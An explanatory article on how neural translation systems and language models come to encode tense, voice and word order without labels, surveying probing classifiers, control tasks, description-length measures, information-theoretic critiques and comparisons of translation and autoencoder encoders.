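# How language models learn tense, voice and word order without labels

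## What does it mean to learn a property that nobody labelled?

An *unlabelled property* is a feature of a text that no one marks and that is not a training target. Developers train machine translation systems and language models on sentences, adjusting them until they give high probability to the right words. No one labels the sentences as past tense or passive, yet researchers who examine the trained networks can often recover tense and voice from the numbers inside them.

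Dobreva, Zhou and Bawden (2019), in *Document Sub-structure in Neural Machine Translation*, collected Wikipedia biographies in several languages and matched the corresponding sentences. One English sentence is "On 11 December 2013 Poirier was appointed Quebec Delegate General in New York." Its French counterpart is "Le 11 décembre 2013, elle est nommée déléguée générale du Québec à New York." Both sentences are passive, but the English one is in the past tense, while the French one narrates the same past event in the present, as French biographies often do. A translation system that trains on this pair receives only the words, without labels for voice or tense.

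Unlabelled text still contains evidence of tense and voice. "Was" suggests the past, and "was appointed" suggests the passive. But this evidence is weaker than a label and can mislead. In French, "elle est nommée" ("she is appointed") is a present passive, while "elle est arrivée" ("she arrived") is an active past, even though both combine the same auxiliary verb with a participle. A model can learn to separate the two only from the rest of its training text.

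### Tense, aspect, voice and word order

Tense places an event in time, so "she writes" is present and "she wrote" is past. Aspect concerns how the speaker presents the event, as complete ("she wrote the letter"), ongoing ("she was writing the letter") or repeated ("she used to write letters"). All three examples are in the past, so tense alone doesn't distinguish them.

Voice concerns which participant becomes the subject. The active sentence "the dog chased the cat" and the passive "the cat was chased by the dog" describe the same event, but the subject does the chasing in the first and is chased in the second. The passive also lets a writer leave out the doer, as in the sentence about Poirier, which omits who made the appointment.

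"Word order" has two senses. In one, it means the position of each word in a particular sentence. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, and only their positions show who chased whom. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), a program that sorts documents by topic can often ignore such differences, but a translation program cannot. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) give the example of "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, with the three words in reverse order.

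In the other sense, word order is the order a language normally uses for subject, verb and object. English normally puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object, while Japanese puts the verb last. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, adds that languages differ in how strict they are about this, and that even so-called free word-order languages do not arrange their words at random. A network could track the exact position of every word it reads and still treat subject-first and verb-first sentences as equally likely, so the two kinds of knowledge need separate evidence.

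### How the networks train

A neural network computes with numbers. It turns each word into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list. The list that a network computes at one layer, for a word or for a sentence, is a *hidden state*. In a recurrent network, the kind that the early translation experiments used, the state after word number $t$ is

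$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ stands for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, and $f$ is a function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, training sets. Each state thus depends on everything the network has read so far. Most current language models use a different design, the transformer, in which the state of one word can draw directly on the states of others. It too computes a hidden state for each word at each layer.

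Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translation system from two such recurrent networks. The first, the *encoder*, reads the source sentence and ends in a hidden state $v$ of 8,000 numbers. The second, the *decoder*, starts from $v$ and writes the translation one word at a time, giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

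$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Training raises the average logarithm of this probability over all the sentence pairs, in this case about 12 million in English and French.

Suppose a system of this kind is learning to translate the Poirier sentence from French into English. After "On 11 December 2013 Poirier", the correct next word is "was". If the decoder gives "was" a probability of 0.5, the loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is about 0.7. If it gives "is" a higher probability and "was" only 0.05, the loss is about 3. Training traces this loss back from the decoder's output through the whole system, including the encoder, and adjusts the weights to make "was" more likely next time. An encoder state that records the time of the event lowers the loss, so training can encourage such a state even though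 the category "past" appears nowhere in the calculation.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that a single list of numbers could not carry enough information about a long sentence. Their encoder keeps a separate hidden state for every source word, and their decoder uses a weighted average of these states as it writes each word. Researchers have since been able to look for a grammatical property in the state of one word or in a summary of the sentence.

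A language model does the decoder's half of the job without a source sentence. In *next-token prediction*, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. An *autoencoder* is a useful comparison because it receives the whole input and has to reproduce it. It can discover structure because it must compress the input, which it can do only by exploiting regularities. But Elman pointed out that repeating each item of a sequence as it arrives is trivial and requires no sensitivity to order. Even an autoencoder that must compress a full sentence into one hidden state needs only enough information to reproduce the words "was appointed", while a translation system needs the information that determines their French translation.

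"Unlabelled" is a relative term. Translation systems learn from human answers, since people wrote the target sentences, but nobody labelled the voice or tense of those sentences. Information about these properties comes only from the words the translators chose.

### The labelled route

Developers can also label a property directly. English has one word "you", while German speakers must choose between the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, wrote rules that classified German film subtitles by their pronouns and imperative verbs, with the help of a parser (a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence). The rules labelled 0.48 million of the 5.58 million sentence pairs as polite and 1.09 million as informal. The researchers then added a marker for the politeness of the German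 sentence to the end of the English one. They marked only half of the labelled pairs at a time, so that the system would still work without a marker. They also gave neutral sentences random markers at the same rate, so that the system would learn to ignore markers irrelevant to the translation.

The user of the finished system picks the marker. On 2,000 test sentences with "you" in the English, the system without markers produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 informal ones. The polite marker changed these counts to 1,728 and 64, and the informal marker changed them to 28 and 1,831. But "You foolish boy" was translated informally whichever marker the researchers chose. The system had evidently also learned, from the subtitles alone, that some English words go with informal German.

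Yamagishi, Kanouchi and colleagues (2016) applied the method to voice in *Controlling the Voice of a Sentence in Japanese-to-English Neural Machine Translation*. Japanese often omits the subject, so that one sentence from a scientific paper can yield either "This paper introduces recent topics on recycling" or "Recent topics on recycling are introduced." Their rule counted an English sentence as passive if its main verb was a past participle with a form of "be" attached to it, and as active otherwise. By that rule 444,451 of the 827,503 training sentences, a little over half, were passive. They then examined 200 test translations by hand under each of several settings:

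| Setting | Translations with the intended voice |
|---|---|
| No marker (intended voice: that of the human translation) | 72.0% |
| Marker copied from the human translation | 89.5% |
| Marker predicted from the Japanese | 87.5% |
| Every sentence marked passive | 87.5% |
| Every sentence marked active | 75.5% |

The average over the four settings with markers is 85.0%. One person did all the checking, so the figures are rough, but the failures make sense. "The telomerase activity is high" has no passive form, so no marker could produce one. The verb "detect" had 2,858 passive uses and 468 active ones in the training data, and one translation with it stayed passive even under the active marker.

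The technique spread quickly. *Transfer Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (Lakew, Erofeeva and colleagues, 2018) lists later work that controls a text's subject domain or gender agreement, and uses such a flag to select the language a system translates into. Sennrich and colleagues had already suggested controlling tense this way.

Markers let us control a property only if somebody has thought of it in advance and can detect it reliably. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) made a related complaint about networks that learn from labels. Training a network on grammatical roles such as "agent" assumes that the linguist's categories are correct, and it leaves open where a learner in the real world would find the labels. Elman preferred tasks whose inputs and targets anyone can observe,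 such as the next word.

### From Harris to Elman

The hope of finding categories in text alone goes back to the American linguist Zellig Harris, who wanted to describe a language purely by the environments in which its elements occur. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) recounts an example from a 1954 paper by Harris. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost entirely the same environments, whereas "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. Someone with no dictionary could infer from this which two words are close in meaning. *Distributional Semantics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, presents today's large language models as a generalisation of this approach. Harris also saw that the approach has limits. "Bumped into a pole" can describe a small accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland, and the immediate environment of "pole"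 is the same in both cases.

Elman applied the idea to a neural network in 1990. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate". Elman coded each word as 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0s, so the code for "cat" was no more like the code for "mouse" than the one for "smash". He trained the network to predict the next word, over six passes through the 27,354 words. He then froze the weights, averaged the 150-number hidden states each word produced, and grouped the words by the similarity of these averages. The grouping separated verbs from nouns. Within these groups, it divided verbs by whether they take an object and nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals.

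In a footnote, Elman passes on Tony Plate's warning that the averaging may create a statistical artefact. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their average hidden states could resemble each other for that reason alone.

Elman's 1991 experiment used no averages and examined a property the network had to carry across a sentence. In "boy who boys chase chases boy", the verb "chases" must agree with the first "boy", although another noun and verb come between them. Nothing in the input marked a word as singular or plural, noun or verb, or subject or object, and "boy" and "boys" had unrelated codes. Elman tracked the 70 numbers of the hidden state word by word through this sentence and its plural counterpart, neither of which had occurred in training. The hidden states for the two sentences differed along one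 direction, depending on whether the main subject was singular or plural. This difference lasted through the relative clause and disappeared at the main verb, after which the subject's number was no longer relevant to the prediction.

These small experiments raise three questions that later research has pursued. The first is why the data suffice. Elman generated his sentences from a tiny grammar, yet his 1991 network failed when it was trained on complex sentences from the start. It succeeded only when it was trained on simple sentences first. Ordinary text is far larger and messier, and it may not contain enough evidence about aspect, for example.

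A network may keep some properties and drop others. Elman's network dropped grammatical number once it stopped mattering. Sutskever and colleagues plotted their encoder's states for a few phrases and found them sensitive to word order but fairly insensitive to voice, as one might expect if a translation can change the voice and keep the meaning. But Shi, Padhi and Knight found in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* that translation encoders do record voice. The two results are compatible because a two-dimensional plot of an 8,000-number state shows only the two directions in which the examples vary most, so a property can be present in the state but missing from the plot. Researchers therefore turned to probes, small classifiers that they train to predict a property from a frozen model's hidden states.

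A model may not use everything it records. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the hidden states of Elman's network distinguished the second relative clause from the first, although the network didn't need this distinction because the same kinds of words can follow in both. A researcher who found the distinction would have been wrong to conclude that the network's predictions depended on it.

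## How can a probe find a property the model was never taught?

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled sentences to predict a property, such as tense, from a model's hidden states. The labels are used only to train the probe, after the model's own training has ended, and this doesn't change the model. If the probe can tell past from present using the hidden states alone, those states must differ in some way that correlates with tense. But a probe can also score well by learning the task from its labels, so researchers need to know how much of its accuracy is due to the model.

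### The procedure

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, looked for tense in the encoders of systems that translate from French. They worked as follows:

1. They trained each translation system on 1.3 million sentence pairs and then froze its weights.
2. They ran 50,000 French sentences through the encoder and saved the hidden state $h$ of each word (1,000 numbers).
3. They looked up the tense of each verb (present, future, imperfect or simple past) in a dictionary of French word forms, leaving out ambiguous forms.
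4. They fitted a classifier that predicts the tense from $h$.
5. They tested the classifier on verbs from about 2,500 new sentences.

The classifier is a logistic regression:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ contains 1,000 weights for each of the four tenses and $b$ contains one number for each, so $Wh + b$ is a list of four scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. Fitting adjusts the 4,004 numbers in $W$ and $b$ to make the correct tenses more probable. It does not propagate gradients past $h$, so the encoder does not change.

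Since each score is a weighted sum, this classifier can separate two tenses only with a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. A property that it recovers is called *linearly readable*. Some researchers prefer a non-linear probe, usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. It can draw curved boundaries and find properties that the model stores in a more complicated way, but it can also compute more of the property itself instead of reading it from the hidden states.

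A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. If 85% of the verbs in the test sentences were in the present tense, that score would hardly beat the *majority baseline*, the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common label. Belinkov also lists stricter comparisons, including a probe on the word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the network takes context into account. At the upper end, the accuracy of human annotators, or of a model trained directly on the labels, shows how much room for improvement is left.

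### Predicting a meaningless feature

Bisazza and Tump showed that probes can be badly misleading. They assigned an arbitrary feature to a random half of the French vocabulary and trained probes to predict it from the word embeddings. The feature was meaningless, and the translation system had no way to learn it. Yet a linear probe predicted it with 86% accuracy and a non-linear probe with 98%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

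The probes succeeded because a word embedding is the same every time the word occurs. "Maison" has the same vector in the test sentences as in the training sentences, so a probe can memorise an answer for each word. It can memorise tense in the same way, learning that "était" is imperfect and "sera" is future even if the vectors of imperfect verbs have nothing in common.

Bisazza and Tump split the 30,000-word vocabulary into random halves, trained the probe only on words from one half and tested it only on words from the other. They averaged the results over five such splits. A probe can carry tense over to new words if the encoder represents verbs of the same tense in similar ways, but it can't do this for an arbitrary feature. Under this test, the word embeddings did no better than the majority baseline on tense, and only the hidden states computed in context beat it.

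### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure memorisation instead of preventing it. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on 5.5 billion words, and with part-of-speech tags for English. The 45 tags distinguish nouns from verbs, and also past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. "Dog" might thus become an adverb everywhere. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that the most common labels are about equally common in both tasks. The difference between the two results is the probe's *selectivity*:

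$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on random tags, so much of its score could come from memorising words. Shrinking it to 10 units lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised its selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the usual way to limit a probe, but it did not help, leaving the 1,000-unit probe with a selectivity of 4.1.

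In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe also often tagged the word ending in "-s" as a plural name, where the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden states did not contain this category and that the probe created it by combining two separate pieces of information: the word looks plural, and it is part of a name.

Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on its first and barely more than on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%). The second layer and the untrained network differed much more in selectivity, at 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is harder for a probe to recover from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the model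 has computed about the word.

Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the answers to a control task. A random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states usually do record the word. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, which matters for voice. A word recurs in the test data with the same random tag, but most sentences occur only once, so a probe that memorised a sentence's random label could rarely reuse it.

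### Measuring effort in bits

A probe that has found a real regularity should need few examples and a simple rule. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for 0.99. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits.

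Bob must also have the probe, and the *online code* gets around sending it. Alice sends a first small batch of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on this batch, and Alice uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $m$ examples in the first batch and $S$ batches in all, the total length is

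$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{n \in B_j} \big[-\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_n \mid h_n)\big]$$

where $B_j$ is batch number $j$ and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the batches before it. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. If tense corresponds to one clear direction in the hidden states, a probe finds it early and the remaining labels cost little. If the probe has to memorise the answer for each word, every new word is expensive.

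They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a non-linear probe. In this table, layer 0 is the word embeddings:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code length for the random tags, measured in bits, was almost twice as long. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight, while code length led to the right one in all ten.

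Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe itself and pays for its complexity:

$$L = \sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 q_w(y_n \mid h_n)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$$

The sum is again the code length of the labels. The KL term is the code length of the probe's weights $w$, which grows as their distribution after training, $\beta$, departs from a distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Training under this code removes units that would add more to the code length of the weights than they save on the labels. A probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 33 and 49 for the real tags at layer 0, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes agreed closely, which suggests that a small probe and a small number of examples are two signs of the same strong regularity.

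### Comparison with untrained networks

Random labels test the probe itself. To test whether the model's training made any difference, researchers can probe a model with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran labelled sentences through untrained recurrent networks with random weights. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. As another baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag.

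| Task and amount of probe training data | Word's most frequent tag | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all data | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Parts of speech, 1% of data | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe had all the training data, an untrained network with random weights came within about 3 points of the best model at tagging parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights mix a word with its neighbours without erasing them, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words from a hidden state, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. The trained models' advantage in tagging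 must therefore come from something other than a better record of the neighbouring words. This advantage was much larger when the probe had only 1% of the data and could memorise less.

Code length shows the difference without limiting the probe's training data. On another set of part-of-speech labels, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with the same layer given random weights. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

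### Does a model add any information?

All these remedies assume that a probe can either detect structure in the hidden states or learn the task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property $T$, such as the tense of a verb, and a sentence $S$, it is

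$$I(T;S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tense beforehand and $H(T \mid S)$ is what remains once we have the sentence.

A model turns the sentence into hidden states $R$ by a fixed calculation. Processing can lose information but never create it, a result known as the data-processing inequality, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Now assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the states, and the same inequality applies in the opposite direction, giving $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$. It follows that

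$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

If a model gives different sentences different hidden states, a sentence's hidden states contain exactly as much information about its tense as the sentence itself. This assumption is mild if we ignore rounding, because a space of several hundred dimensions has plenty of room to keep all sentences apart. The result doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights that keeps sentences apart. We therefore don't need an experiment to show that tense is "present" in the hidden states.

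Pimentel and colleagues also conclude, against common practice, that the most accurate probe, however large, gives the best estimate of the mutual information, because a probe can only underestimate it. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language. They point out that a lookup table with no trained weights is the ideal solution to a control task.

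Instead of control tasks they propose *control functions*, which remove something from the hidden state, such as all trace of the context. The *gain* is the information lost in this way:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

According to Belinkov, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that gain and selectivity are almost equivalent criteria, both in theory and in experiments.

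Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain in eleven languages for the multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. They compared it with fastText, a set of ready-made word embeddings that don't take context into account. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. The gain was larger for the grammatical relations between words, but never above about 12%. In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was slightly negative, which is impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data, which left their probes short of the ideal. This failure also weakens the case for ignoring how hard a property is to extract, and they themselves urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" precisely.

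### Information that a classifier can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the proof but deny that probing tries to estimate mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't account for the work needed to decrypt it. Similarly, if we replaced every sentence with a unique number, the numbers would carry as much information about tense as BERT's hidden states, but no simple classifier could extract it.

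They therefore use a measure known as $\mathcal{V}$-information, which limits the reader to a chosen family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big]$$

The second expression is the average loss of the best classifier in the family. If the family contains every possible function, the measure is ordinary mutual information and the objection holds. If the family contains only linear classifiers, processing can increase usable information, because a network can convert a sentence into a form where a weighted sum gives the tense. Choosing a linear probe therefore means adopting a hypothesis about how the model stores the property.

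Two of the original critics, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), took a similar approach in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measuring how much information a learner can extract after a given number of labelled examples. Processing can help by this measure too, but it can also hurt, because with very few examples a learner given BERT's many numbers overfits and does worse than one that ignores them. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches $\mathcal{V}$-information under suitable conditions. These replies preserve probing as a method but weaken the claim it supports. A successful probe shows that a certain kind of classifier can read a property easily, and a failed one shows only that this classifier could not do so with the examples it had.

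Hewitt and colleagues also found a fault in the usual comparison with word embeddings. Imagine a hidden state that records the part of speech only of ambiguous words, such as "love". It contains exactly what the context adds, but it would score worse than the embeddings, since most words are not ambiguous. *Conditional probing* gives the embedding $B$ to both probes and the hidden state to only one of them:

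$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, conditional probing shows that part-of-speech information from context persists into deeper layers, and that only the information already in the embeddings fades. The ordinary comparison suggests that part-of-speech information as a whole fades in the later layers.

### Practice after Belinkov's critique

In a 2022 review in *Computational Linguistics*, Belinkov advises researchers to set upper and lower bounds, add suitable controls and, if the claim is about how easily a property can be extracted, measure the probe's complexity. Belinkov also argues that researchers can find only properties they thought of in advance, and that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

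Probing became less common soon afterwards. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suggest that awareness of the method's limits may explain the decline. This is probably not the only cause, since the total number of studies also peaked in 2022 and researchers were turning from bidirectional models to models that predict the next word. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding the syntactic information they looked for. That rate hardly varied between grammatical phenomena, although the models' actual performance did, which is a reason to treat the probing results with caution.

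Researchers who still use probes have kept the controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives random tags to words in an African part-of-speech dataset, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard baseline. It concludes from high selectivity that the hidden states genuinely encode a property, which is too strong a conclusion given the dispute over control tasks.

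*Derivational Probing* (2025) builds on the structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert$ between two words approximates the number of grammatical links separating them. The newer method measures how much each further layer improves the recovery of one part of the sentence, such as the subject phrase, then averages the layer numbers, weighting each by its improvement. It can therefore show that one part of a sentence's structure becomes readable at an earlier layer than another, even if a probe eventually recovers both.

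Researchers also use controls when probing for properties of more than single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To account for this, one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes score higher than this control by an average of about 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control could be used when probing for voice. English passives often contain "by" and tend to be longer than the matching actives, so a researcher could shuffle the labels only among sentences of the same length that all contain "by",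 or all lack it.

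## What do translation models learn about the grammar of the sentences they read?

Researchers can train several systems on the same source sentences and vary only the output each must produce. If a probe then finds different properties in their encoders, the training target is the likely cause. Shi and colleagues used this design in 2016 to compare translating sentences with copying them, and later studies compared different target languages. Large language models have since surpassed the systems in these experiments, most of which were recurrent networks.

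### Voice and tense in a translation encoder

Shi and colleagues first tested whether a translation model encodes a sentence's voice. They trained a system to translate English into French on text with 110 million English words, then ran 10,000 separate English sentences through its encoder, which compressed each sentence into 1,000 numbers. A linear probe trained on 9,000 of these compressed sentences identified the voice of the other 1,000 with 92.8% accuracy. Always guessing "active" would have been 82.8% accurate. The same procedure gave 82.7% for an English autoencoder, no better than guessing.

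For the main experiment they built five systems. All of them read English, but each learned to write something different:

- a French translation
- a German translation
- the same English sentence
- a copy of an English sentence whose words were already in random order
- the parse tree of the sentence, written as a string of brackets and labels

The parser learned grammar from explicit labels, so it gives a rough upper limit. Shi and colleagues used the two autoencoders as a lower limit. The 4 million English sentences for the German system and the autoencoders came from the same collection.

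Every system was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with extra memory that helps it carry information across many words. None had attention, the weighted average of word states that Bahdanau and colleagues used, so the decoder's only information about the source sentence was the encoder's final state.

The researchers probed for three properties of each sentence: its voice, its tense (past or not) and its top-level structure, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. They also probed for two properties of each word: its part of speech and the type of the smallest phrase around it. On voice and tense, the two translation encoders matched the parser, which was trained on parse trees, at about 95% accuracy, while both autoencoders stayed at about the majority baseline. On the other three properties, all five systems beat the baseline, but the translation encoders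 were still far ahead of the autoencoders. Memorised words may explain part of the word-level scores, but are less likely to explain the results for voice and tense.

Probes predicted parts of speech and phrase types more accurately from the lower of the two layers, and sentence-level properties, especially tense, more accurately from the upper one. A word and its neighbours are usually enough to identify its part of speech, but identifying the tense of a sentence requires finding the main verb, which may explain why probes predicted tense better from the upper layer.

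Shi and colleagues also removed the least useful of the 1,000 units step by step until ten remained. Those ten predicted voice and tense almost as well as the full set but did much worse on the other properties. This is partly expected, since ten numbers can separate two classes more easily than 45 parts of speech. But in the parser's lower layer, ten units came much closer to the full set on parts of speech, so the translation encoders seem to spread this information across more units.

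### Parse trees from a frozen encoder

Shi and colleagues tested how much of a sentence's whole structure, beyond its voice, each encoder recorded. They froze the encoder, trained a new decoder to write parse trees from its final state, and tested the results on 2,416 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The F1 score in this table combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the system found. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn a predicted tree into the correct one, so lower is better.

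| Original task of the encoder | Trees that could receive an F1 score | F1 | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying scrambled English | 818 | 46.6 | 34.4 |
| Copying English | 796 | 59.4 | 31.3 |
| Translating into German | 974 | 80.3 | 17.1 |
| Translating into French | 1,093 | 79.3 | 17.8 |
| Parsing | 2,362 | 89.6 | 11.5 |

The F1 scores overstate the performance of every system except the parser. More than half of the trees from the other encoders had the wrong number of words, so they received no F1 score, and each system's score covers a different set of sentences. Edit distance is fairer because it covers nearly all the sentences, and the translation encoders are well ahead on that measure too.

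For a stricter comparison, the researchers used only the 569 sentences for which all five systems produced a usable tree. These averaged 12.5 words, against 23.5 in the full test set. The French system scored 86.6 on them, the German one 85.4 and the ordinary autoencoder 70.9. Translation therefore had an advantage of about 15 points on short sentences, but this comparison gives little evidence about long ones.

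Trees from the French encoder had only slightly more errors than the parser's in joining phrases with words like "and", but over 16 times as many errors from giving the main word of a phrase the wrong part of speech. In one sentence, the decoder labelled "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and so missed the whole prepositional phrase. The parser made such errors only about once every 18 sentences, so the encoder's trees still had only about one per sentence.

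### Information that is present but hard to read

Despite its failure on voice, the autoencoder may still have encoded whether a sentence was active or passive. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, scoring 89.1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a text matches a reference. Since it had no attention, everything it reproduced came from the encoder's final state. Shi and colleagues point out that one could rebuild the English sentence with the autoencoder's decoder and then run an ordinary parser on it to determine whether it was passive.

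Two encoders read the same kind of English text and retained enough information to perform their tasks, but a linear probe could separate active from passive sentences only in the translation encoder's states. The other encoder's states therefore contained information about voice, but not in a form the probe could use. This illustrates the difference between mutual information and usable information.

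The decoders' tasks may explain the difference. A decoder that copies can treat "was" like any other word, but one that translates a passive into French has to choose among several constructions, and the choice affects the auxiliary, the participle and sometimes the subject. A signal shared by all passives can guide this choice for thousands of verbs. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

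Researchers have repeatedly found the gap between translation and copying. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained four-layer attention-based systems on United Nations documents. They probed the English encoders for semantic tags such as "event in the simple present", which label a word's meaning in context.

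| Encoder layer | Translation into Arabic | Into Spanish | Into French | Into Russian | Copying English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.1% | 82.1% |

The translation encoders improved slightly with depth, while the autoencoder got worse, even though it scored 96.6 BLEU at copying. Its decoder could use attention to retrieve each source word in turn, so copying required the encoder to represent little about the sentence as a whole.

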